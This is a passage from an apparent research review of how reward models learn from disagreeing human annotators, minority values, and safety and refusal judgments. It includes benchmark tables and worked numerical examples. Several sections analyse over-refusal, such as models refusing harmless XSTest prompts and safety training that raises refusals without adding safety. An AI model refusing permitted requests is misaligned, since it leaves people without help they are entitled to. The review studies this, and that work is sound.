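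| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

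The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as Bradley-Terry. If the test pairs resembled the full datasets, each test set had only 55 to 75 significantly contested pairs, so any of these AUROC figures could be off by several hundredths. The improvement looks real, but even the best model gives an agreed pair a higher disagreement score than a contested one about a third of the time.

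The earlier method in the table learned only from which response won. Fang and colleagues prove that such data cannot determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability the same. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs avoid this problem, because doubling the means and standard deviations would change the predicted share of ties.

When a dataset lacks ties and preference strengths, Fang and colleagues propose labelling whether each response is better than two fixed thresholds. For example, if a response's score has a 0.84 probability of exceeding a threshold of −1 and a 0.5 probability of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. The method improved results on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the threshold labels came from another reward model or a language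 model judge, so the estimated spread may partly reflect that model rather than the annotators.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, while people who split into two camps may produce two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small generative network to draw many possible scores for a response, and these scores can form any number of peaks. They tended to form more separate peaks as disagreement among repeated human ratings grew. One version of the model learns from pairs that record only a winner and a loser, and its training targets place the two exactly one point apart. A type of response that wins some comparisons and loses others would then tend to have two peaks, no matter how mild the annotators' preferences were.

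*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of reward functions, each of which gives a response a single score. The share of functions that favour a response should match the share of annotators who do. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, for example, seven out of ten equally weighted functions should too. The method doesn't require a record of which annotator cast which vote.

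### Data maps of subjective labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues found a link between disagreement and low confidence on a data map, and the same link appears in more subjective data. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) drew maps for three datasets of social media posts that people had judged for offensiveness or hate. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for five epochs on one aggregated label per post, then compared the model's confidence in that label with the share of annotators who had voted with the majority.

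| Dataset | Posts | Labels per annotator | Correlation, aggregated labels | Correlation, individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | 479 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 17 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The model was less confident on posts that divided the annotators, although it never saw how the votes had split. Inconsistent majority labels on similar posts could cause this. The correlations account for only 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence, so most of it must have other causes. The first dataset is also unusual. It contains the same tweets as the SemEval competition, and Leonardelli and colleagues note that its makers deliberately chose tweets likely to cause disagreement.

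Confidence on a data map is the probability a model gives to the recorded label, so these results need not conflict with the large margins that Zhang and colleagues found on contested pairs. For example, a model could give its favoured label a probability of 0.8 on every pair. If that label matched the recorded one on 90% of agreed pairs and 60% of contested ones, average confidence would be 0.74 on the agreed pairs and 0.56 on the contested ones.

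To test whether individual labels would help, Anand and colleagues trained DisCo, a model that takes a post and an annotator's identity and predicts that person's label. DisCo still tended to be less confident where annotators disagreed, as the last column of the table shows. Over each whole dataset, it was also less confident in minority votes than in majority votes. But on posts where the first model's confidence in the aggregated label had been below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the minority votes. The researchers take this as evidence that it learned something that majority voting discards.

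Selection could explain much of this reversal. With only two possible labels, a confidence below 0.5 means that the first model already gave the minority's label more probability on average. A second model trained on the same posts will probably do the same, even if it learns nothing about individual annotators. Anand and colleagues also read some posts where DisCo was very confident in the minority vote, including an antisemitic joke that the majority had called inoffensive. They judged the majority labels to be wrong, so in those cases low confidence had correctly identified a bad label.

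A better test is whether DisCo predicts different labels for different annotators of the same post. On the two datasets with only two labels, it confidently predicted both labels for a notable share of contested posts, but it learned a single label for more than half of them. On Measuring Hate Speech, it confidently learned more than one label for only about 12%. The researchers attribute this to how few posts each annotator labeled in that dataset, which gives the model little chance to learn any annotator's views.

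Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had more data per person. In their main dataset, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, averaging about 4,800 posts each. They gave a single model a separate output for each annotator and took the majority of its predictions. This raised the F1 score for detecting hate speech, which combines precision and recall, from 57.3 to 59.5. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%, so the model raised fewer false alarms and missed more hateful posts. The spread of its predictions also tracked human disagreement better than the usual measures of uncertainty did. Accuracy results were mixed on a second dataset, about emotions.

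*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, suggests that such gains in accuracy are not general. In 16 comparisons with training on majority labels, neither soft labels nor individual labels changed the F1 score by a statistically significant amount. Both changed which comments the model and the annotators labeled alike more than they changed the overall level of agreement.

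## Whether minority values are harder to learn

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a well-fitted reward model does not learn the minority's labels. This matters less if everyone is occasionally in the minority, because the model still serves everyone about equally well. But if the same people are always in the minority, the model fails a group with consistent values of its own, and its average accuracy barely reflects the failure.

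### An example with two groups

Suppose that 80% of annotators belong to one group and 20% to another. Members of each group agree among themselves, but the two groups prefer opposite responses on a quarter of prompts. A model that always follows the majority matches every label from the larger group. It matches the smaller group only on the three-quarters of prompts where the groups agree, so

overall accuracy = 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%

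All the unlearned labels come from the smaller group. Overall accuracy would also be 95% if each annotator held an unusual view on a random 5% of prompts, but then the model would serve everyone equally well. Only a breakdown by annotator or group distinguishes the two cases.

Noise makes the gap harder to see. If every annotator picks the wrong response by accident one time in five, the same model matches 80% of the larger group's labels and 65% of the smaller group's. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, and the smaller group accounts for only 30% of the unlearned labels. Most unlearned labels can therefore come from the larger group even if the model never sides with the smaller one.

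In this example, a model trained only on the smaller group's labels would do as well as one trained only on the larger group's, so the smaller group's values are no harder to learn. Minority values could also be harder to learn even from that group's own labels, for instance because a model has seen little text that expresses them. To test for that, researchers would have to train a model on some of one group's labels and measure how well it predicts the rest.

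### Annotators who often dissent

The clearest gap appears when researchers group annotators by how they vote. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on three datasets about offensive language, irony and toxicity. A model trained on majority labels was less accurate for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority than for everyone else, by 14 points on two datasets and 20 on the third.

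Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a model that predicts the majority's choice must do worse on people who often choose differently. The dissenting quarter also includes careless annotators. But when the researchers gave the model a learned representation of each annotator, the gaps fell to 7, 12 and 5 points. Much of the dissent therefore seems to follow patterns that carry over to new posts, unlike random mistakes. These patterns don't necessarily reflect values, though, since a worker who clicks "not offensive" every time is also very easy to predict.

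Dissenters may have nothing else in common, so their ratings alone can't show whether a minority group's values are harder to learn. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used data from US annotators who had rated the offensiveness of texts from 0 to 4 and answered questions about their demographics and online experiences. A model given only the text predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88 points. The average error was 0.89 for annotators who belonged to the group that a text targeted, so by this measure their ratings were about as hard to predict as anyone else's.

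The model predicted the targeted group's average rating less accurately than the average for all annotators, with an error of 0.76 against 0.49. But only five people rated each text, so the targeted group's average often depends on one or two people, which alone would make it vary more.

Adding demographic information lowered the error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding the answers about online experiences lowered it by the same amount. With both, the error was 0.69 for all annotators and 0.73 for members of targeted groups. Background therefore explains some of the disagreement, but most of the error remains. The errors also didn't correlate with group size. Ratings from Native American and nonbinary annotators were among the easiest to predict, and ratings from liberals were among the hardest.

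In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how they labelled instead of by background, across 40 datasets in 18 languages. This improved accuracy measured against majority labels, which doesn't show that the models recovered minority judgments.

### Safety ratings by demographic group

For *DICES*, a dataset of safety ratings, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had US raters judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained, including 13 multiracial raters and 21 to 25 raters from each of the Asian, Black, Latine and white groups. Each of the 104 rated every conversation, so readers can compare groups on the same material.

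Latine raters agreed with each other most when measured by inter-rater reliability, but white raters did when measured by the share who chose their group's most popular answer. The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. So when a minority of raters calls a conversation unsafe, the expert often agrees with them. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are not a neutral standard.

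*AltRA-Test* (2026) uses DICES, which contains only human ratings, to check whether language models can act as safety raters. Roughly, a model passes if it can join a panel of raters without lowering the panel's agreement. Four models passed with panels drawn from all raters. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna failed among Latinx raters.

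Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the only model that passed everywhere is a small open one. But there are only 22 Latinx raters, and their high reliability may make the test harder to pass. The result also comes from prompted models, and reward models may behave differently.

Other studies of prompted models find gaps between groups. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), models' content-moderation judgments on three datasets were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth dataset, the pattern varied by model. Telling a model which group to represent seems to help only a little. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a small Gemma model rated the safety of images. Naming the rater's demographic group in the prompt raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, but the improvement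 was inconsistent.

### Reward models across countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring reward accuracy by group. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries discussed controversial topics with language models and scored the responses. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and tested two general reward models on people from each of seven countries, before and after further training on that country's data.

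| Country | OpenAssistant, before | OpenAssistant, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 55% | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| South Africa | 64% | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| New Zealand | 57% | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Australia | 60% | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| Mexico | 52% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Israel | 63% | 66% | 63% | 63% |
| Canada | 60% | 64% | 69% | 70% |
| Average | 59% | 62% | 63% | 63% |

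Both general models were barely better than chance on Mexican preferences, and Tülu 3 did 17 points better on Canadian ones. These differences may not be reliable, because some test sets may come from only a few people. The researchers included countries with more than 20 respondents and kept 15% of people for testing. They also left out the US and the UK, whose views they treat as the majority's, so the table cannot show whether the models fit the majority better.

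Training on local data added less than 4 points on average for OpenAssistant and almost nothing for Tülu 3. It should have helped much more if the general models did badly only because annotators from other countries had outvoted the local ones. The local values may be hard to learn, but the training sets may also be too small or the labels too noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's ratings of very similar items in PRISM were often inconsistent.

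Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the pairs that the general model had misordered. After training on all of a country's data, the OpenAssistant model ordered only 27% of these correctly. Training on only the country's misordered pairs raised this to 63% but lowered accuracy on all pairs to 47%. These averages imply that the model got only about 35% right among the pairs that the general model had ordered correctly. It had apparently learned to reverse the general model's preferences more than anything specific to a country.

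Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely reward models match groups' opinions, rather than how accurately they judge pairs of responses. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people in general much more closely than others did, but the order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

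Models can produce similar rankings without sharing a set of values. Models that score all the answers nearly equally will all seem closest to the same groups, those whose members divide most evenly. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that average reward scores differ significantly between groups in every reward model tested. These differences don't establish that accuracy differs between groups, because a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

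As of late 2026, no published study seems to have compared a reward model's accuracy for majority and minority demographic groups on the same pairs. It is therefore unknown whether minority groups account for a disproportionate share of the pairs that reward models fail to learn.

### Disputes over what counts as hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so all three workers saw some harm but disagreed about how serious it was.

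The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| Training | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
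| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate outputs | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

They conclude that majority voting discards minority values and that none of these training methods can recover them. But the lower accuracy on disputed posts is weak evidence for this, because they scored every prediction against the majority label. Suppose a share p of all possible annotators would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. A panel of three splits two to one for "hate speech" with probability 3p²(1 − p), and two to one for "offensive" with probability 3p(1 − p)². Among split panels, the majority therefore chooses "hate speech" with probability p. If p is 60%, a model that always predicts the label most annotators would choose will match only 60% of split panels. An accuracy of 58% is about what a good model would get if annotators were that divided.

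The model trained on majority labels was much more confident when it was wrong, as one would expect when training treats a two-to-one vote as certain. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that reward models may become overconfident in the same way. HateXplain contains no information about annotators' backgrounds, so the study cannot show whose values were in the minority.

### How training combines hidden groups

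Reward models normally don't see who labelled a pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's income or religion. They prove that standard training combines hidden groups by a rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of a = average, over all responses b, of P(a random annotator prefers a to b)

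This matches the Borda count, a voting system in which each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. According to the theorem, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of responses, and a model that can give each response any score.

The reason is that the upward and downward pushes on each response's score balance when the loss is at its lowest. They balance when the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given rival, so it also has a higher Borda count.

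This rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with or without a joke about an ethnic minority. The joke raises the satisfaction of 80% of annotators by 1 unit each and lowers that of the other 20% by 10 units each, so average satisfaction falls by 1.2 units. But annotators prefer the joke in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the plain answer. The margin would be the same if the other 20% lost 1,000 units each. In a similar example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training then removes information that the poorer students badly need.

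With only two responses, the Borda count always favours the one that most annotators prefer. With three, it may not. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

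(The table leaves out each response's tie with itself, which doesn't affect the order.) Response B ranks first, although 60% of annotators prefer A. A minority can thus raise a response that everyone finds acceptable, but only if the data includes other responses for comparison, since A would rank first without C. Many preference datasets have just two responses per prompt, so the theorem describes real training only approximately.

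Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone. Recording the strength of each preference would supply some of the missing information. But if strong preferences are then given more weight, the model may cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which they warn could be dangerous.

### Whether to suppress or represent minority judgments

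In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat minority judgments as noise to correct. They train image generators with DPO and count both annotators' mistakes and "valid but niche preferences" as minority samples. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, one generator's score on a quality measure dropped from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half the gain from DPO. Their method therefore gives less weight to pairs it identifies as minority samples.

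The experiment shows that random errors are harmful, but it doesn't show the same for sincere minority tastes, which follow patterns that random flips lack. The method may also identify minority judgments poorly. It compares several saved copies of the model and multiplies the average doubt about a label (one minus confidence, in data-map terms) by the variance of the pair's margin. With the five checkpoints from the data-map example as the copies, Pair E would score about 0.70, Pair C 0.25 and Pair D 0.02. Pair D, which behaves like a steady minority vote, would therefore lose the least weight.

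Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, takes the opposite position, arguing that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model that learns what each person prefers could serve the minority better without serving the majority worse.

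Part of the evidence for this position is weaker than it looks. Gârbacea cites Fleisig and colleagues as evidence that models systematically mispredict minority annotators, but their text-only model predicted individual members of targeted groups about as well as it predicted everyone else. The argument from tastes doesn't depend on that claim, because two people can want different amounts of detail even if a model predicts both people's preferences equally well.

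A stronger objection is that some minority judgments are mistakes and some sincere ones are harmful, such as a consistent preference for responses that demean other people. Gârbacea answers that personalisation should have limits. Style, tone and level of detail could vary freely, while personalisation on value-laden topics would need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would be the same for every user.

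These limits deal well with differences in taste, but they don't settle disagreements about what is harmful, such as those in DICES and HateXplain. If the same limit on harmful content applies to everyone, people who would set it elsewhere are still overruled. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them, but developers would still have to decide whose safety labels to train on.

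Fleisig and colleagues suggest a criterion for that decision. They argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms the group, because they have relevant experience and would bear the harm. This is a reason to give some minority judgments extra weight without assuming dissenters are always right. But members of a group often disagree, and the researchers warn against treating a group as having a single opinion.

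Oh and colleagues instead judge minority preferences by how far they depart from a general reward model. They treat small departures as likely cultural differences, and give large ones less weight because they consider them more likely to be errors or extreme views. This rule penalises the smallest minorities most, even when their judgments are sincere, as does discarding the labels with the highest loss.

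### Telling a value from an error

Repeated labels from the same person are the most direct evidence that a minority judgment is sincere. Suppose that 5% of annotators really do prefer the less popular of two responses, and that everyone picks the wrong response by accident 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a dissenting annotator is sincere:

| Times the annotator chose the less popular response | Probability that the preference is sincere |
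|---|---|
| Once out of once | 32% |
| Twice out of twice | 81% |
| Three times out of three | 97% |

A single dissenting vote is more likely to be a mistake than a sincere preference, but a second one from the same annotator makes a sincere preference much more likely. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is false if the annotator misunderstood the instructions or remembers their first answer.

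Annotators' reasons can help detect misunderstandings. HateXplain's workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared workers who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on the same post. In 58% of these comparisons, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. The overlap was about the same as between workers who chose the same label. Inattentive reading is therefore a poor explanation for most of these splits. But a worker with no settled view could highlight the same words and choose either label, and the researchers accept that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise.

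Agreement within a group is further evidence that a judgment is not an accident. If 15 of the 22 Latine raters in DICES gave the same verdict against the overall majority, it is very unlikely that they all did so by independent accidents. A judgment may pass all of these tests and still be one that a model should not follow, since people can hold prejudices consistently, give reasons for them and share them with others.

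DICES and HateXplain each contain only one judgment per annotator for each item, so neither can be used to test whether annotators judge the same item consistently over time. Aroyo et al. and Mokhberian et al. both describe separating sincere disagreement from annotator error as unfinished work.

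## Whether refusals and other safety judgments are harder to learn

Developers rely on preference training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so it matters whether models fail to learn safety judgments more often than other judgments. No published study seems to have measured this directly. Indirect evidence suggests that clear-cut refusals are easier to learn than most judgments and that borderline cases are harder. Many pairs in the standard safety datasets also don't record which responses are safe, so a model could learn the preferences in all of those pairs without learning when to refuse.

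### A test for over-representation

A direct test would compare how often safety pairs and other pairs are difficult, in the sense of high held-out loss:

disproportion = (share of safety pairs that are difficult) ÷ (share of other pairs that are difficult)

A ratio of 1 would mean that safety pairs are difficult exactly as often as the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 10,000 pairs, that 1,000 of them concern safety, and that 2,000 are difficult. If 350 of the difficult pairs concern safety, the rates are as follows:

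| | All pairs | Difficult pairs | Share that are difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pairs | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
| Other pairs | 9,000 | 1,650 | 18% |

The ratio is 1.9, so safety pairs are heavily over-represented among the difficult pairs, even though more than four in five of those pairs don't concern safety. If only 200 of the difficult pairs concerned safety, both rates would be 20% and safety pairs would not be over-represented.

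A high ratio could come from label errors rather than from hard judgments. Suppose that careful annotators re-judge the difficult pairs and find label errors in 200 of the safety pairs and 150 of the others. Without those pairs, 19% of the safety pairs (150 of 800) and 17% of the others (1,500 of 8,850) are difficult, and the ratio drops to 1.1, so most of the original gap came from bad labels. The choice of measure can also affect the ratio, because refusals are often short and a test based on probabilities could make them look easier than they are.

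As of late 2026, no study appears to report this ratio for any preference dataset. A crude substitute is to compare errors on the two parts of HH-RLHF. Cui and colleagues' reward model misordered 29% of held-out helpfulness pairs, and the one in *A Long Way to Go* misordered 32% of held-out harmlessness pairs, which gives a ratio of 1.1. But the two models were trained differently, so a gap this small is weak evidence that harmlessness judgments are harder to learn.

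### Clear-cut refusals

Revel and colleagues provide evidence that reward models learn to value harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, each response in HH-RLHF had. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to a response's score, compared with other responses to the same prompt.

Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the reward model that had not trained on HH-RLHF, but raised it by 2.09 points in the one that had. The effect of eloquence was smaller with that training, at 0.81 points compared with 1.40. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differed only in harmlessness, the probability of preferring the harmless one would be 30% without HH-RLHF training and 89% with it.

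This coefficient is an average, and the later model still misordered some pairs, more often when the rejected response was harmless or a refusal. So in some of the misordered pairs, the annotator probably picked the more harmful response and the model ranked the safer one first. These count as failures to learn, but learning them could make a model less safe. In others, the annotator may have rightly rejected a needless refusal, and the model's error would encourage over-refusal. The regression doesn't separate these cases, and it depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when other language models did the labelling.

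Benchmarks for reward models allow a more direct comparison between safety and other subjects. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give a reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones for each prompt, and count a success if the correct one gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 450 safety prompts each come with one refusal, which is correct, and three responses that comply. The "ties" category is scored differently, because its questions have many equally good answers. The results for 21 leading reward models and language model judges were:

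| Category | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 80.5% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Safety | 88.1% | 92.2% | 96.9% |
| Ties | 67.2% | 81.1% | 90.6% |
| Factuality | 67.4% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics | 61.7% | 70.5% | 89.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 35.0% | 45.0% | 66.3% |

Safety judgments seem fairly easy to learn, though the training data makes a noticeable difference. Safety was the second-easiest category, and the lowest safety score was higher than the highest factuality score. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on only a broad mix of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, safety was the best category for all six starting models, at 78% to 87%. A different mix, designed for training reward models, raised safety scores to between 84% and 92% for the five starting models they tried it with.

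These scores probably overstate how well reward models judge safety. Refusing is always correct in this category, so a model that scored every refusal above every other response would get a perfect score without distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. Many refusals also begin with the same few phrases, which are as easy to detect as the slurs that made hate speech easy to classify in Ethayarajh and colleagues' work. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid requests on which users might reasonably disagree, which removes many of the hardest cases. Even so, their published example is a request for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun, and some people would prefer careful instructions to a refusal.

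Safety pairs also seem easy to learn when researchers clean the training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept only the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which a language model judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. They then used ordinary DPO to train three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs. Other developers had removed the models' built-in refusals, so the models had to learn safe behaviour from the pairs. The trained models correctly ranked 88.9%, 86.1% and 83.6% of held-out pairs. None of the models that Chen and colleagues tested on unfiltered HH-RLHF pairs scored above 47%.

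The improvement has several possible causes besides the subject of the pairs. The filter removed ambiguous pairs as well as wrong labels, and training ran for five epochs. If the safe responses were mostly short refusals, their length alone would have raised ranking accuracy. Still, accuracy this high would be very unlikely if models generally had difficulty choosing safe responses over unsafe ones.

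One study of HH-RLHF suggests the opposite. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on the text of the responses. All ten scored below 0.74 on AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. When the models were also given each response's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84.

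All four signals come from the text, so the original models had evidently missed useful information in it. They may have learned too little about refusals and toxicity. But each signal had only a weak effect by itself, and the improvement covers helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together, so the result doesn't show that safety was the main weakness.

### Borderline requests

A model that has learned to prefer refusals also needs to learn when refusing is wrong. XSTest is a set of prompts for testing over-refusal. Some are harmless but look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and others are similar but really are unsafe. The original *RewardBench* (2024) scores the two kinds separately, along with plain refusals and prompts from Do-Not-Answer, another collection of requests that models should decline. Two of the better reward models from that time had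 the following accuracy:

| Type of pair | Model built on Llama 3 | Model built on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals, first set | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Plain refusals, second set | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| XSTest, should respond | 96.4% | 86.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 62.5% | 61.8% |

The Mistral model made about five times as many errors on XSTest prompts that deserved an answer as on those that deserved a refusal. The Llama model did equally well on both, so learning to refuse does not have to lead to over-refusal. Both models did far worse on Do-Not-Answer than on the other sets, so an average safety score can hide large differences between kinds of safety judgment.

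Small changes to a prompt or response can also make a model misjudge cases it originally got right. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on such changes, using safety prompts from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and found that nearly all the models were at high risk of getting worse. The weaknesses showed much more clearly on RewardBench 2, where leading models score around 90% for safety. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on fixed prompts, but comparing two sets of safety prompts doesn't show that safety judgments are more fragile than other judgments.

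More safety data may not help equally with every kind of harmful request. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divided harmful prompts into three types. Some contain explicitly harmful material, such as racial slurs, but no malicious intent. Others, such as sarcastic insults, have malicious intent but no explicitly harmful material. The rest have both. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 260,000 general examples plus varying amounts of safety data, and used GPT-4 to judge whether its responses were harmless.

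Safety improved quickly and then levelled off on prompts with malicious intent, but it was still rising at the largest amounts of data on prompts with explicit material, so the model had not finished learning those judgments. The researchers think this is because the model lacked relevant knowledge. For example, acetaminophen is a common painkiller, but acetomorphine is another name for heroin. A model that doesn't know the difference can be safe only by refusing to discuss either, and labels that reward refusals would encourage it to do so. With more safety data, the model's general abilities tended to get worse, and the researchers report that it refused more often without becoming reliably safer.

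Kumar and colleagues did not find this side effect. After ordinary DPO on their cleaned pairs, their three models refused at most 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts on average. Their training sets had only about 7,400 pairs, and their models started with no tendency to refuse, which may explain the difference. XSTest may also be too easy to reveal milder over-refusal, since its prompts mostly test whether a model recognises that an alarming word has a harmless meaning.

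The results by type of request suggest that models learn some safety judgments much better than others. Across the three models, the rate of harmful responses after ordinary DPO was 0% for child sexual abuse, 7% for hate, harassment and violence, and 8% for physical harm. It was 36% for fraud, 42% for unqualified professional advice and 44% for political campaigning. Lack of examples explains part of the difference. Request types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a harmful response rate of 30% overall, compared with 17% for the rest. But child sexual abuse was the rarest type, at 0.9%, so a few examples can be enough when the rule is clear and similar rules apply to other requests.

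The high rates for political campaigning and professional advice don't necessarily mean that those judgments are hard to learn. When Kumar and colleagues selected their training pairs, the judge's definition of "unsafe" covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, but didn't mention campaigning or professional advice. The models may therefore have had almost nothing to learn from on those subjects.

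Annotators disagree about the right answer to some borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals were a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. One user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response says there are none, and the other lists some. Another user asks what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government; one response refuses, and the other treats the question as an interesting design problem. Annotators also disagree about how a model should refuse. When a user asks why Latinos are privileged, both responses challenge the assumption, but one apologises and corrects it directly while the other discusses privilege and oppression more generally.

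A reward model can do very well on safety benchmarks and still be confident where people are divided. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had the highest safety score in RewardBench 2, at 96.9%. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on MultiPref, where it gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages cover all subjects, but there is no obvious reason why the model would be less confident about refusals.

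### Annotators with different safety policies

Annotators can disagree about safety because they hold different values or because they follow different rules about what to label. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a method for inferring each annotator's rules from their labels alone. They applied it to the 350 conversations in DICES, using 123 ratings of each.

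They listed concepts that might matter for safety, such as false claims, requests for advice, or a chatbot changing the subject, and had a language model mark which were present in each conversation. They then fitted a small set of rules to each annotator's labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation is predicted to be "unsafe" if it matches at least one rule and "safe" otherwise. Comparing these rules with rules fitted to the safety experts' labels shows where an annotator judges safety differently from the experts.

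To check the method, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to label data as two imaginary annotators, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. The fitted rules correctly showed that the annotator who considered weapons safe relied more on drug-related concepts, and the other more on weapon-related ones. In tests on data labelled by ordinary language models, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the held-out labels, so they still miss a good deal of a labeller's behaviour.

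Among the human annotators, the researchers identified three ways of departing from the experts:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot's response was fine. The instructions were to judge only the response, so the researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the task.
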